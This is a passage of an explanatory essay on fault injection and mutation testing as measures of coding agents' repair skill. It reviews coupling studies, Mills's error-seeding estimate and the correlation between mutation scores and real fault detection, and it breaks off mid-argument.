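# Injected faults as a measure of how well coding agents repair and oversee software

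## What injected faults are and what a score on them is used to claim

An injected fault is a defect that someone deliberately puts into working software. Software engineers have injected faults since the 1970s, mostly to measure how well tests catch bugs. If a set of tests misses a planted bug, it probably misses other bugs too. Evaluators now use the same method on coding agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop so that it can read files, run commands, edit code and see the result before its next step. The evaluator breaks a working program, gives it to the agent, and records whether the agent finds or repairs the fault.

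Such scores are easy to produce, but users care about the faults that programmers, and increasingly other models, introduce while trying to write correct code. Success on planted bugs may not predict success on these faults. Researchers raised this concern about human testers almost as soon as they began planting bugs.

### Faults, failures and tests

Offutt's *A Practical System for Mutation Testing* defines a failure as incorrect external behaviour, such as a wrong output, and a fault as the incorrect statement that causes it. "Bug" is the everyday word for a fault, and engineers also use it for a wrong setting in a configuration file. A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody runs the faulty line on an input where the error matters.

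A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The oracle is whatever decides whether the result is right. It is usually a set of tests, but it can also be a person or a trusted copy of the program.

A real fault is one that arises while people or models are trying to write correct software. The most mechanical injected faults are mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change made by a fixed rule, such as "replace one comparison operator with another". People write hand-seeded faults and try to make them realistic. Ten people, mostly unaware of each other's work, wrote the faults for the Siemens suite, a set of seven small C programs that testing researchers have reused many times. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, point out that the realism of such faults is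 a subjective judgment, whereas anyone can write down a mutation rule and run it again. Model-made bugs, the newest kind, come from a language model that was either told to break the code or broke it while doing something else, such as adding a feature.

SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for coding agents, uses real faults. According to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), the agent receives a code repository and the text of an issue (a user's or developer's report of a problem) and must produce a patch that passes tests it has not seen. Each task comes from a real GitHub issue and the change that closed it. According to *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026), a task includes a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, further tests that guard against damage to unrelated behaviour, and a "gold" patch containing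 a working fix. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks in which its patch passes. Benchmarks of injected faults for repair agents mostly keep this format but replace the historical bug with a planted one.

### One function and three mutants

The course notes *Lecture 2* use a Java function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
        return a;
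    return b;
}
```

One mutant changes `a < b` to `a > b`. A second deletes the `if` statement, leaving only `return b`. A third changes `a < b` to `a <= b`. A single test checks that `min(2, 1)` returns 1.

On the mutant with `a > b`, the comparison is true, so the function returns 2. The test fails on this mutant and passes on the original, so testers say that it kills the mutant. The mutant that always returns `b` gives the correct answer, 1, so the test misses the fault. A test can expose it only with an input in which `a` is the smaller number. The mutant with `a <= b` differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, when it returns `a` instead of `b`. Since these are the same number, no test can kill the mutant. Testers call it an equivalent mutant, and it is arguably not a fault.

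| Version | `min(2, 1)` | `min(1, 2)` | `min(5, 5)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| `a > b` | 2 (killed) | 2 (killed) | 5 |
| `return b` only | 1 | 2 (killed) | 5 |
| `a <= b` | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Offutt gives three conditions for a kill. Execution has to reach the changed statement, the change has to produce a wrong intermediate state there, and that wrong state has to affect the output. The call `min(2, 1)` fails the second condition because the deleted `if` would have done nothing.

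The mutation score is the share of mutants that a set of tests kills, and it depends on whether equivalent mutants are counted. The test `min(2, 1)` kills one of the three mutants here. Offutt excludes the equivalent mutant, so the test kills one of two, and adding `min(1, 2)` raises the score to 100%. If the equivalent mutant were counted, no set of tests could score above two thirds. Excluding equivalent mutants requires identifying them first, and the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) notes that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure gets it right for every program. One mutant of `min` takes only a moment to check, but Offutt's Fortran version of the function yields 44 mutants. Andrews and colleagues, who had thousands, treated a mutant as equivalent if no test in a large pool killed it.

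A second complication is that any test that kills the `return b` mutant also kills the `a > b` mutant, so `a > b` requires no additional tests. Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation Testing Advances*, call such mutants redundant and warn that they inflate the score. If the experimenter drops `a > b`, the score of `min(2, 1)` falls from 50% to zero, although neither the test nor the function has changed. A percentage on injected faults always depends in this way on which faults the experimenter counts.

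### Why evaluators inject faults

The oldest reason for injecting faults is that real ones are in short supply. Andrews and colleagues say that real programs of a suitable size with real faults are hard to find and prepare, and that the faults are often too few for statistics. Space, a program of about 6,000 lines from the European Space Agency that they studied, came with 38 real faults. Four classes of mutation rule gave 11,379 mutants that compiled, so many that the researchers ran only every tenth one.

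Builders of benchmarks for agents have the same problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-at-Scale* that real tasks appear only at the pace of real development, and each one needs an environment in which the old code still runs. For some kinds of fault, real examples are very scarce. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) began with an audit of more than 10,000 commits in 12 open-source projects and found few usable performance fixes. Many fixes were bundled with new features or framework upgrades, so nobody could tell which part of the change had improved performance. Injecting faults avoids this scarcity at modest cost. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, made 1,300 cases from six Java projects for about $16,500, or roughly $13 a case.

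With an injected fault, the evaluator also knows which lines changed and can confirm that the change does harm. Qi and colleagues plant each bug in code that an existing test runs, rebuild the project, and keep the case only if that test exposes the bug. Chen and colleagues keep a candidate only if it makes at least one previously passing test fail. In mutation testing terms, both groups keep only the mutants that the project's tests kill, which excludes equivalent mutants.

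The filter also removes every bug that the project's own tests would have missed, whereas a bug that ended up in a GitHub issue had usually got past whatever tests existed at the time. The "known answer" is also only the behaviour of the original program, which may itself be wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* describes an unplanned example, involving mutants of a small program that converts line endings between operating systems. One author used the program regularly and believed it was correct. One mutant unexpectedly survived a test on a file with mixed line endings, because the original program had a fault of its own and both versions failed in the same way.

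Injecting faults also lets the evaluator control the type and place of each fault. With historical bugs, a difficult type of fault may happen to sit in a difficult part of the code, and the evaluator cannot separate the two effects. Qi and colleagues planted ten types of bug, then rewrote the surrounding calls, data flow and control flow while preserving each bug. They gave agents the location of each bug and asked for a test that exposes it. Agents succeeded less often as more of the program became involved and as the rewriting got deeper, which would be hard to show as directly with historical bugs.

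The most recent reason is memorisation. Models are trained on public repositories, including the fixes in them. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that developers had vetted by hand. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measures leakage by giving models a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, with no access to the code. For each model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model could recall content of the patch or the tests. The second figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, since a model might sometimes guess the name of an affected file from the issue alone.

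*PatchBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in the repair of security holes. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent with access to the whole repository, 22.0% of its patches were close to the developers' own, compared with 8.3% when it saw only the local code. Some of that increase may be innocent, because an agent that can read the rest of a project will also pick up its conventions. Still, *PatchBench* responded by transplanting vulnerabilities and altering the code around where the patch goes, to give agents tasks they had not seen.

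A newly planted bug has no published fix, but in an open-source project the original, correct line is public. A model that remembers the file could restore that line without understanding the bug. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* checked for this by measuring how much of the original code the models could reproduce word for word. The overlap was 7–10% of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and under 25% in the worst case. Wholesale recall is therefore unlikely to explain scores on that benchmark, though the models may have remembered occasional lines.

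### Three claims behind one score

Suppose an agent repairs 80% of the planted bugs in a benchmark. People draw different conclusions from this score, which depend on different assumptions.

The level claim is that the agent would also repair about 80% of real faults. Its success rate on real faults is an average over the kinds of fault that occur, weighted by how common each kind is. The injected score is the same sort of average, but with weights chosen by the benchmark's builder. The two agree reliably only if the injected faults come in realistic proportions and, within each kind, are as hard as the real ones. Otherwise they match only if the errors cancel. A difficulty skew is a systematic difference in how hard injected and real faults are to detect or repair, and injected faults can be either easier or harder.

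The more modest ranking claim is that the agent that does better on injected faults also does better on real ones. This can be true even when the skew is large. Suppose agent A repairs 80% of injected faults and 40% of real ones, while agent B repairs 70% and 35%. The injected-fault scores are twice the real repair rates, but they still rank A above B correctly. Suppose a third agent, C, was trained on thousands of bugs from the generator that produced the benchmark. It repairs 85% of injected faults and 30% of real ones, so it ranks first on the benchmark but last on real faults. The ranking claim therefore requires the skew to affect the agents in roughly the same way, which depends on the agents as much as on the bugs.

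The coverage claim is that the injected faults include every kind of real fault that matters. It can hold even if the faults' proportions and difficulty are both unrealistic, but it fails if a kind is missing. For example, a set of bugs made entirely by swapping operators contains no case in which the programmer forgot that a file might be empty, so even a perfect score on that set is not evidence about such cases. The coupling hypothesis in mutation testing, that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones, partly addresses this problem, but it is a hypothesis about tests, and repairing code is a different task.

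### Mills's estimate

The trouble with the level claim was visible in one of the first uses of planted bugs. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting errors to estimate how many native ones (real faults already in the program) there were. NBS, the US National Bureau of Standards, gives his formula in a report on software testing:

E = I × S / K

Here S is the number of planted errors, K the number of planted errors that testers find, I the number of native errors they find, and E the estimated total number of native errors. If testers find the same share of native errors as of planted ones, then I/E equals K/S.

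Suppose someone plants 100 bugs in a program, and reviewers find 80 of them along with 40 native ones. If reviewers find both kinds at the same rate, the program had an estimated 40 × 100 / 80 = 50 native bugs, so about ten remain. But if native bugs are harder to spot and reviewers find only 40% of them, the program had 100 native bugs, and 60 remain.

If reviewers find planted bugs at rate p and native bugs at rate q, the estimate will be close to the true number of native bugs multiplied by q/p. The counts alone don't determine q/p. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 native bugs, the program could have 50 native bugs with q equal to p, or 100 native bugs with q half of p. Planting more bugs gives a more precise estimate of p but no information about q.

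Mills also gave a confidence level for the claim that a program has at most E native errors. If testers find all S planted errors and no more than E native ones, the confidence is S / (S + E + 1). For example, if they find all 99 planted errors and no native ones, the formula gives 99% confidence that the program has no native errors. This figure is easy to misread because it accounts only for chance and assumes that planted and native errors are equally easy to find. If the tests cannot detect the native errors, the testers will compute the same 99% for a program full of them.

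*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report that the US Air Force published in 1977, credits the seeding idea to Mills and traces the method to wildlife censuses, in which biologists tag some animals and count how many turn up in a later catch. The method assumes that all errors are equally likely to be found, and the report concedes that this may not be true of real programs. There was little hard data, but the general impression was that some errors are easy for anyone to find and others are consistently hard. In that case the estimate is too low, because it in effect counts only the easier errors. *Fault-Based Testing* compares seeded faults to chub and real faults to trout in the same lake. If a wildlife service tags 1,000 chub, and anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, there are about 6,000 untagged chub. The tagged chub can be used to estimate the number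 of trout only if trout are as easy to catch as chub.

One early experiment is more encouraging. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises a study in which researchers took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and produced 408 versions with one seeded error each. They measured difficulty by the mean time until the program failed. Both seeded and native errors ranged from easy to very hard, and the researchers took this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to locate. I think this is fairly weak support, since two groups can both vary widely and still have different averages. The researchers also found that errors of the same type differed in difficulty, and that a seeded error occasionally corrected a native one.

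The ranking claim is easier to check than the level claim. Suppose a second team reviews the same program and finds 60 planted bugs and 30 native ones. If the program has N native bugs, the first team's rate on them is 40/N and the second team's is 30/N, so the first team is ahead whatever N is. Anyone who can confirm that the reported native bugs are real can therefore test a ranking without knowing how many bugs the program has. Testing a level requires a set of real faults collected independently of the reviewers. Testing coverage also requires such a set, because a kind of fault that nobody planted and no reviewer found is not counted in S, K or I.

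## Do tests that catch simple faults also catch real ones?

A mutation rule changes one operator, but a programmer who misunderstands a file format can get forty lines wrong. Mutation testing is useful only if tests that catch the small changes also catch the bigger mistakes. Researchers have been checking this assumption since the 1970s, and their results are the best-developed case for using injected faults in place of real ones.

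### The coupling effect and the competent programmer

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that expose simple errors often expose much more complex ones too. They called this the coupling effect and recommended using it to save work by aiming tests at simple errors.

The companion idea, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to correct. A finite set of tests cannot prove an arbitrary program correct, because the program could pass them all and fail on another input. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, therefore set aside "pathological" programs and assume the rest were written by such programmers.

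Mutation testing needs both the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect. *Foundations of mutation analysis* (2014) explains that the hypothesis lets the tester ignore programs that look very different from the one at hand, while the coupling effect covers interactions between several small faults. Interacting faults can make a failure easier to notice, but they can also hide each other. In the `min` function from the previous section, reversing the comparison or swapping the two return values introduces a fault, but doing both makes the function correct again. If two faults cancel out only on the inputs that the tests use, the tests catch each fault alone but miss the combination.

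According to Liu's reading notes, Offutt's *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* makes the terms more exact by defining a simple fault as one that a programmer can fix with a single change to one source statement, and any other fault as complex. The coupling effect holds only with some probability, because people can construct complex faults that are not coupled to simple ones.

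Early experiments mostly compared mutants with other mutants. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward found that tests good enough to kill the single-change mutants of some Fortran programs also killed more than 22,000 mutants with several changes each. But these compound mutants come from the same rules as the simple ones, and a real fault may be a missing check or a misconceived algorithm that no combination of those rules would produce. Researchers had little data on whether tests that kill mutants also catch real faults until they assembled a large set of real faults.

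### 357 real faults in five Java programs

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. Developers who fix a bug usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it, so the researchers could build one or more pairs of test suites for each fault, with the suites in each pair differing by a single test. One suite passes on the buggy code, and the other includes a new or modified test that fails until the bug is fixed. Some faults had several such tests, which brought the total to 480 pairs.

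The researchers then generated 230,000 mutants of the fixed programs, using four common kinds of rule that replace a constant, replace an operator, modify a branch condition, or delete a statement. They mutated only the classes (units of Java code) that the bug fix had changed. If the fault-revealing test killed a mutant that the rest of the suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

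Suppose a shop ships orders of $50 or more for free. The program rounds prices down before adding them, so an order that should cost exactly $50 comes to $49.99 and the customer pays for shipping. The existing tests use orders of $20 and $80 and miss the bug. The developer fixes the rounding and adds a test with a $50 order. A mutant of the fixed program changes `total >= 50` to `total > 50`. It gives the right answer for $20 and $80, so only the new test kills it. A tester who had set out to kill this mutant would have tried a $50 order and found the rounding bug.

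Just and colleagues found such a mutant for 73% of the faults. They inspected the others by hand to see whether a better set of mutation rules would have helped. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) gives the exact counts:

| Result | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 | 73% |
| Needs a stronger version of an existing rule | 25 | 7% |
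| Needs a new rule | 7 | 2% |
| No suitable rule | 63 | 18% |

Just and colleagues round these shares slightly differently, to 73% coupled, 10% needing a stronger or new rule, and 17% not coupled even with such a rule.

Code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run, accounts for much of the 73%. A test that runs previously untested code will kill many mutants just by running it. In 222 of the 480 pairs, the fault-revealing test increased coverage, and it killed 28 additional mutants on average. In the other 258 pairs, coverage stayed the same, and the test killed only two additional mutants on average. About 40% of those tests killed no additional mutants. So when the old tests already ran the faulty code but missed the bug, few mutants, and often none, would have led a tester to it.

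### The faults that mutation rules miss

Three of the faults that were not coupled to any mutant show what the common rules leave out. Minus signs mark the buggy lines and plus signs mark the fixes.

```diff
- return ... + toolTipText + ...;
+ return ... + ImageMapUtilities.htmlEscape(toolTipText) + ...;

- if (u * v == 0)
+ if ((u == 0) || (v == 0))

- return getPct((Comparable<?>) v);
+ return getCumPct((Comparable<?>) v);
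```

In the first fault, the programmer forgot to escape special characters in text before putting it in a web page. A new mutation rule could imitate this mistake by replacing a call with its argument. The fault with `u * v` is harder to imitate. To find out whether either number was zero, the programmer checked whether their product was zero. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits, so 65,536 times 65,536 overflows to zero. Swapping operators would not reproduce this behaviour. In the last fault, the programmer called the function for a percentage instead of the one for a cumulative percentage. A rule could substitute one function for another, but trying every substitution would produce too many mutants to manage.

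Most of the 63 faults with no suitable rule were bigger than these. In 37 cases the algorithm itself was wrong, and the developer rewrote or modified it. Seven more came from surplus code that the developer had to delete, such as an unnecessary special case. Common mutation rules change or remove existing code, so they cannot add a misguided special case. This matters for the coverage claim because a benchmark built from common mutants would contain few design faults, however many mutants it had.

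### Other programs and other rules

Five well-tested Java programs are a small sample, but engineers at Google found a very similar rate in commercial code. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go. For each bug, they generated mutants on the lines the fix affected, in both the buggy and the fixed version. They counted a mutant as coupled to the bug if the tests that existed before the fix missed it and only the tests that exposed the bug detected it. About 70% of the bugs (1,043) had at least one coupled mutant. The existing tests covered the changes that introduced the bugs, so developers could not have spotted the problem from coverage alone.

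The researchers also examined 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. A stronger rule would have helped with 14 of them and a new rule with 13. The other 23, which included subtle changes to configuration and errors in high-level specifications, had no obvious rule. If that sample is typical, no obvious rule would help with about 14% of all the bugs, close to the 18% in the open-source programs. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing can check whether an algorithm has been implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. According to the programme of ICST (2022), a software testing conference, Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque also found that coupling mostly holds in a newer version of the open-source collection, called Defects4J, but that capturing all the faults would take additional rules.

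Some mutation rules are much more useful than others. Just and colleagues found that real faults were most often coupled to mutants that replace a comparison or logical operator or delete a statement. At Google, removing a block of statements produced the most coupled mutants, though it also produced the most mutants overall.

Another way to reach more faults is to reuse names and constants from the program itself. In *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016) replaced a variable or function name with another of the right type that was available at the same place in the code, and replaced constants with ones used elsewhere in the project. One of these tailored mutants confuses `getPct` with `getCumPct`, the mistake for which Just and colleagues had seen no practical rule. Tailored mutants alone were coupled to 67% of the faults, and tailored and traditional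 mutants together to 80%. The drawback is that the tailored rules produced about four times as many mutants as the traditional ones.

Kim, Park and Yoo (2023), in *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, got better results by using automatic repair tools to generate bugs. TBar, which normally repairs code by applying templates taken from past fixes, produced mutants coupled to real faults in 316 of 493 cases, where a case is a fault paired with one test that reveals it. Major, the tool that Just and colleagues had used, did so in 300 cases with about the same number of mutants. Keeping all of TBar's mutants, more than twice as many, raised its count to 416, or 84%. SequenceR, a neural repair model, produced coupled mutants in only 90 cases when limited to the smaller number of mutants. Many of its edits were pointless, such as checking the same condition twice.

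These percentages therefore depend on how many mutants the experimenter makes. The clearest example is *IBIR* (2020), which describes a tool that uses bug reports to guide where and how it injects faults. The tool produced coupled faults for about 16% of the real faults when it injected five faults per target, and for 36% when it injected 100. Conventional mutation produced coupled faults for less than 1% of the real faults, even with 100 mutants per target.

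That is far from 73%, and sampling explains only part of the difference. Just and colleagues had about 640 mutants for each real fault. If two of the 640 are coupled to the fault, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 29% of the time, so some other difference between the experiments must account for the rest. Still, someone who plants only a handful of bugs in each program cannot rely on a coupling rate that took hundreds of mutants per fault.

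### Degrees of coupling

So far a fault has been either coupled or not, which hides a lot of variation. A mutant might fail ten tests, nine of which also expose the real fault. Under the all-or-nothing definition, the one remaining test can be enough to disqualify it. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, call the earlier approach conservative and propose probabilistic coupling instead. This is the probability that a test which kills the mutant also detects the real fault. Kim, An and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation*, write it as a ratio:

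pc(m) = |K ∩ F| / |K|

K is the set of tests that kill mutant m, F is the set of tests that fail because of the real fault, and vertical bars denote the number of tests in a set. The value is 1 if every test that kills the mutant also detects the fault, and 0 if none of them does or if no test kills the mutant.

The measure is asymmetric. If a mutant fails one test and the real fault fails that test and nine others, the coupling is perfect, although the two behave quite differently. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) pairs a version of this ratio with a symmetric measure, the Jaccard similarity. When each test either passes or fails, this is the number of tests that both faults fail divided by the number that at least one of them fails. The table compares the two measures for a real fault that makes tests 1 and 2 fail.

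| Tests that kill the mutant | Probabilistic coupling | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0 |

The one-directional measure is the right one for choosing tests, because the aim is to find the real fault and extra failures do no harm. The symmetric measure is more relevant when a mutant is meant to replace a real fault in an experiment.

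In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad applied an even stricter standard. They generated 32,002 mutants for 144 real faults, all on the lines that differed between the buggy and fixed versions. They called a mutant a strong substitute if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, with the same failed check or the same type of error. Only 9.9% of the mutants met this standard, but 51% of the faults had at least one mutant that did. The share of faults with a strong substitute ranged from 27% in a JavaScript compiler to 60% in a mathematics library. In the compiler, internal validity checks caught many of the mutants and produced failures unlike those of the real faults.

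Experimenters also cannot pick good substitutes for real faults by how they look. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* compares four fault-injection tools, including one based on a language model, and finds that faults that look like real ones do not necessarily behave like them.

### From tests to agents

To defend a benchmark for coding agents on the strength of these results, someone would need an argument like this:

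1. Most real faults are coupled to at least one simple injected fault.
2. The faults in the benchmark are of this coupled kind.
3. If two faults make the same tests fail, they are about equally hard for an agent to locate, understand and repair.
4. An agent's score on the benchmark is therefore close to its success rate on real faults.

There is good evidence that most real faults have a coupled mutant. Two large studies of different software found that about 70% do, and richer sets of mutation rules raise the share to 80% or more. The exceptions are concentrated among design errors, so measures based on injected faults cover those errors poorly as well as being less precise overall.

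A coupling study tests whether at least one suitable mutant exists among hundreds, but a benchmark score averages over all the faults the builder kept. If a builder kept only those of Gay and Salahirad's mutants that compile and fail at least one test, 19,548 would remain, and about 16% of those would be strong substitutes for the real fault. Even that share is generous for most benchmarks, because Gay and Salahirad put every mutant on lines where a developer had made a mistake, whereas most benchmark builders plant bugs without a particular real fault in mind.

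The usual filter for injected bugs makes the match worse in one respect. Builders tend to keep a bug only if the project's existing tests expose it, but Just and colleagues, like Petrović and colleagues, counted a mutant as coupled only if the tests from before the fix had missed it. Suppose the shop's developers have not yet noticed the rounding bug. A benchmark builder who changes `>=` to `>` in their program will see every test pass and discard the mutant. The filter thus removes mutants that are coupled, in this sense, to bugs the project's tests still miss.

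The premise about equal difficulty is the weakest, because coupling is a relation between faults and tests. A test only has to fail, not find the cause or write a correction, so the same tests can detect two faults that differ greatly in how hard they are to repair. In the shop example, the same $50 test exposes both the mutant and the original bug. An agent can repair the mutant by adding an equals sign, but to repair the original bug it has to notice that the total is a cent short, trace the error to the rounding, and change how the program adds up prices. Just and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether tools for locating and repairing faults would do as well on real faults as on mutants.

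The size of real fixes suggests that this difference is common. Undoing a typical mutant takes one edit in one place, while the changes that fixed the bugs in Google's code affected a median of 46.5 lines in three files. Petrović and colleagues did not trim those changes, so some of the lines may have had little to do with the bug.

A good argument for coupling is that agents run tests, read error messages and trace them back through the program, as well as reading source code. If a mutant and a real fault make the same tests fail with the same errors, an agent starts from much the same evidence in both cases, so some of the diagnosis should carry over. Gay and Salahirad found such matches, which they call strong substitutes, for about half of the faults they studied.

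Kim, An and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They recorded which tests failed when they mutated each method (a named block of code) in a program, then used those records to guess where real faults were. Their simplest model looked for mutants that failed exactly the same tests as the real fault. It ranked a faulty method first for 77 of 357 faults and in the top ten for 204. In their main result, the technique ranked a faulty method first for 113 of 224 faults. The programs had between about 1,500 and 5,000 methods each, so these results are far better than chance. The conditions in this experiment were favourable, because the tests that reveal each fault were already available when the researchers ran the mutants. Even so, the results show that mutants reproduce enough of a real fault's pattern of failing tests to help locate it.

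This supports a link between coupling and locating faults, but not between coupling and repairing them. Kim, Park and Yoo used TBar both to generate bugs and to repair them, on the same collection of real faults. It produced coupled mutants in 84% of cases, but found a patch that passed the tests for only 50 of 231 bugs, or 22%. The comparison is rough because a repair tool must also find the right place to edit, and producing one suitable mutant among many is easier than producing a patch that passes every test. Still, it shows that a set of small edits can imitate the detectable effects of most real faults without being able to fix most of them.

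The reply also depends on what the agent sees. An agent that starts with a failing test can use the behaviour that a mutant shares with a real fault. An agent on SWE-bench gets no failing test, so it first has to reproduce the failure from the issue. A reviewer who only reads a proposed change has no failing test either, and for that task coupling gives very little reason to expect injected and real faults to be equally hard to spot.

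## Does detecting more mutants go with detecting more real faults?

Coupling studies look for one useful mutant among hundreds, but researchers more often run a test suite on all of a program's mutants and assume that a suite with a higher mutation score would find more real faults. Benchmark scores for agents also combine many results, so evidence about this assumption is more directly relevant to them than evidence about coupling.

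For test suites, the level claim is that a suite that kills 75% of the mutants also detects about 75% of the real faults. The ranking claim is that, of two suites, the one that kills more mutants also detects more real faults. Researchers have disagreed about both claims since 2005, largely because bigger suites tend to detect more mutants and more real faults.

### Equal detection rates in one program

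Andrews and colleagues tested the level claim on eight C programs. Space has real faults, and the seven programs in the Siemens suite have hand-seeded ones. Each program had a large pool of existing tests, with 13,585 for Space. From each pool, the researchers drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and calculated the share of mutants and the share of faults that each suite detected. The table gives the medians for Space and four of the Siemens programs.

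| Program | Faults | Mutants killed | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 real | 75% | 76% |
| Replace | 32 hand-seeded | 93% | 68% |
| Tcas | 41 hand-seeded | 91% | 76% |
| Printtokens | 7 hand-seeded | 98% | 57% |
| Printtokens2 | 10 hand-seeded | 99% | 90% |

In Space, the detection rates for mutants and real faults differed by 1.4 percentage points on average, which is too small to matter in practice. In the Siemens programs, the detection rate for hand-seeded faults was 6 to 34 percentage points lower than for mutants. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants resemble real faults and that hand-seeded faults are harder to detect than real ones.

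The second conclusion is indirect, because no program had both real and hand-seeded faults, and Space is more than ten times as long as the largest Siemens program. On average, 14% of the tests in Space's pool detected a given real fault, while 3.5% of the tests for the Siemens programs detected a given hand-seeded one. The researchers therefore checked whether Space had better tests, which could explain the difference. Better tests should also have made Space's mutants easy to kill, but those mutants were harder to kill than the mutants of every Siemens program except Tcas.

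A more likely reason is how the Siemens suite's creators chose its faults. They discarded every proposed fault that 350 or more tests detected, about 38% of the total, and dropped another 18% as too hard. The remaining faults are therefore hard partly because of this selection, and the experiment does not show that people who try to write realistic faults make them too hard. Removing the bugs that agents solve easily from a benchmark will also lower scores, however realistic the original bugs were.

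The matching averages in Space also don't show whether suites with higher mutation scores find more real faults. Every suite had 100 tests, but the share of real faults detected ranged from 53% to 97%, while mutation scores ranged only from 65% to 82%.

Andrews, Briand and colleagues followed up on Space in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, comparing the two rates suite by suite. They built each suite as a tester with a coverage target might, adding a test only if it reached new code. They made 230 suites for each of four kinds of coverage, with coverage from 50% to almost 96%. They fitted a straight line to predict the share of real faults a suite detects from its mutation score. For the simplest kind of coverage, the line had a slope of 0.967 and accounted for 91% of the variation between suites. Predictions based on the mutation score alone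 were off by 8–10% of the true value on average.

That is nearly ideal support for both claims, but it comes from one program with 34 usable faults. The suites that covered more code also contained more tests, up to 150, so part of the close fit may only reflect suite size.

The researchers also warned that the level might not carry over to other settings. If a team reviews its code carefully before testing, the easy faults will be gone, and the remaining ones will be harder to detect than the average mutant. They suggested using only the harder mutants in such cases. When they kept only mutants that fewer than 5% of the tests killed, or fewer than 1.5%, suites needed very high coverage to detect many of them.

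### The same faults with different mutants

In *The use of mutation in testing experiments* (2011), Namin and Kakarla repeated the 2005 experiment on the same C programs and tests. They used Proteum, a tool with 108 mutation rules, instead of four classes of rule. According to Andrew Brooks's review of the paper, hand-seeded faults were again harder to detect than mutants, but this time mutants tended to be harder to detect than real faults.

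Just and colleagues report that the replication also found only a weak correlation in Space between the mutation score and the rate of real fault detection. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, where 0 means no such tendency.

The program, its faults and its tests had not changed, so the close match between 75% and 76% must have depended partly on the mutation rules. Anyone making a level claim therefore has to check it for the rules that produced the injected faults.

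Namin and Kakarla also studied Java programs, where mutants were harder to detect than hand-seeded faults, the reverse of the result for C programs. Brooks points out that in three of the four Java programs, every test suite detected fewer than 30% of the mutants, so the tests may have been unusually weak. Namin and Kakarla concluded that results based on mutants are highly sensitive to the mutation rules, the size of the test suite and the programming language.

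### A correlation across 194 faults

Space is a single program, but Just and colleagues studied real faults from five programs. Their coupling study used developer-written tests, but a correlation needs many suites for each fault, so they generated 35,141 suites with three automatic tools. For 194 of their 357 faults, at least one generated suite detected the fault and at least one missed it. For each of these faults, they calculated the correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault.

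The paper plots the correlation coefficients between mutation score and real fault detection by program instead of listing them, and describes them as usually strong or moderate. For faults with no coupled mutant, the correlation was negligible or negative. In four of the five programs, mutation score correlated with real fault detection significantly more strongly than code coverage did.

Coverage could again explain part of the result, so the researchers also compared pairs of suites, one that detected the fault and one that missed it, counting only the mutants in code that both suites ran. The table shows how many faults still had a significant difference in mutation score. The effect size is roughly the chance that the suite that detected the fault had the higher mutation score, so 0.5 would mean no relationship.

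| Program | Faults with a significant difference | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | 21 of 22 | 0.74 |
| Closure | 27 of 32 | 0.66 |
| Math | 76 of 80 | 0.79 |
| Time | 18 of 18 | 0.81 |
| Lang | 40 of 42 | 0.77 |

That makes 182 of 194 faults. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.71 or more large, and only Closure's effect is smaller. But Just and colleagues did not control for the number of tests in each suite.

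### How size alone can produce a correlation

Suppose each test of a program has a 10% chance of detecting a certain real fault and, independently, a 10% chance of killing each of 100 mutants. Killing mutants is then no evidence that a test will find the fault.

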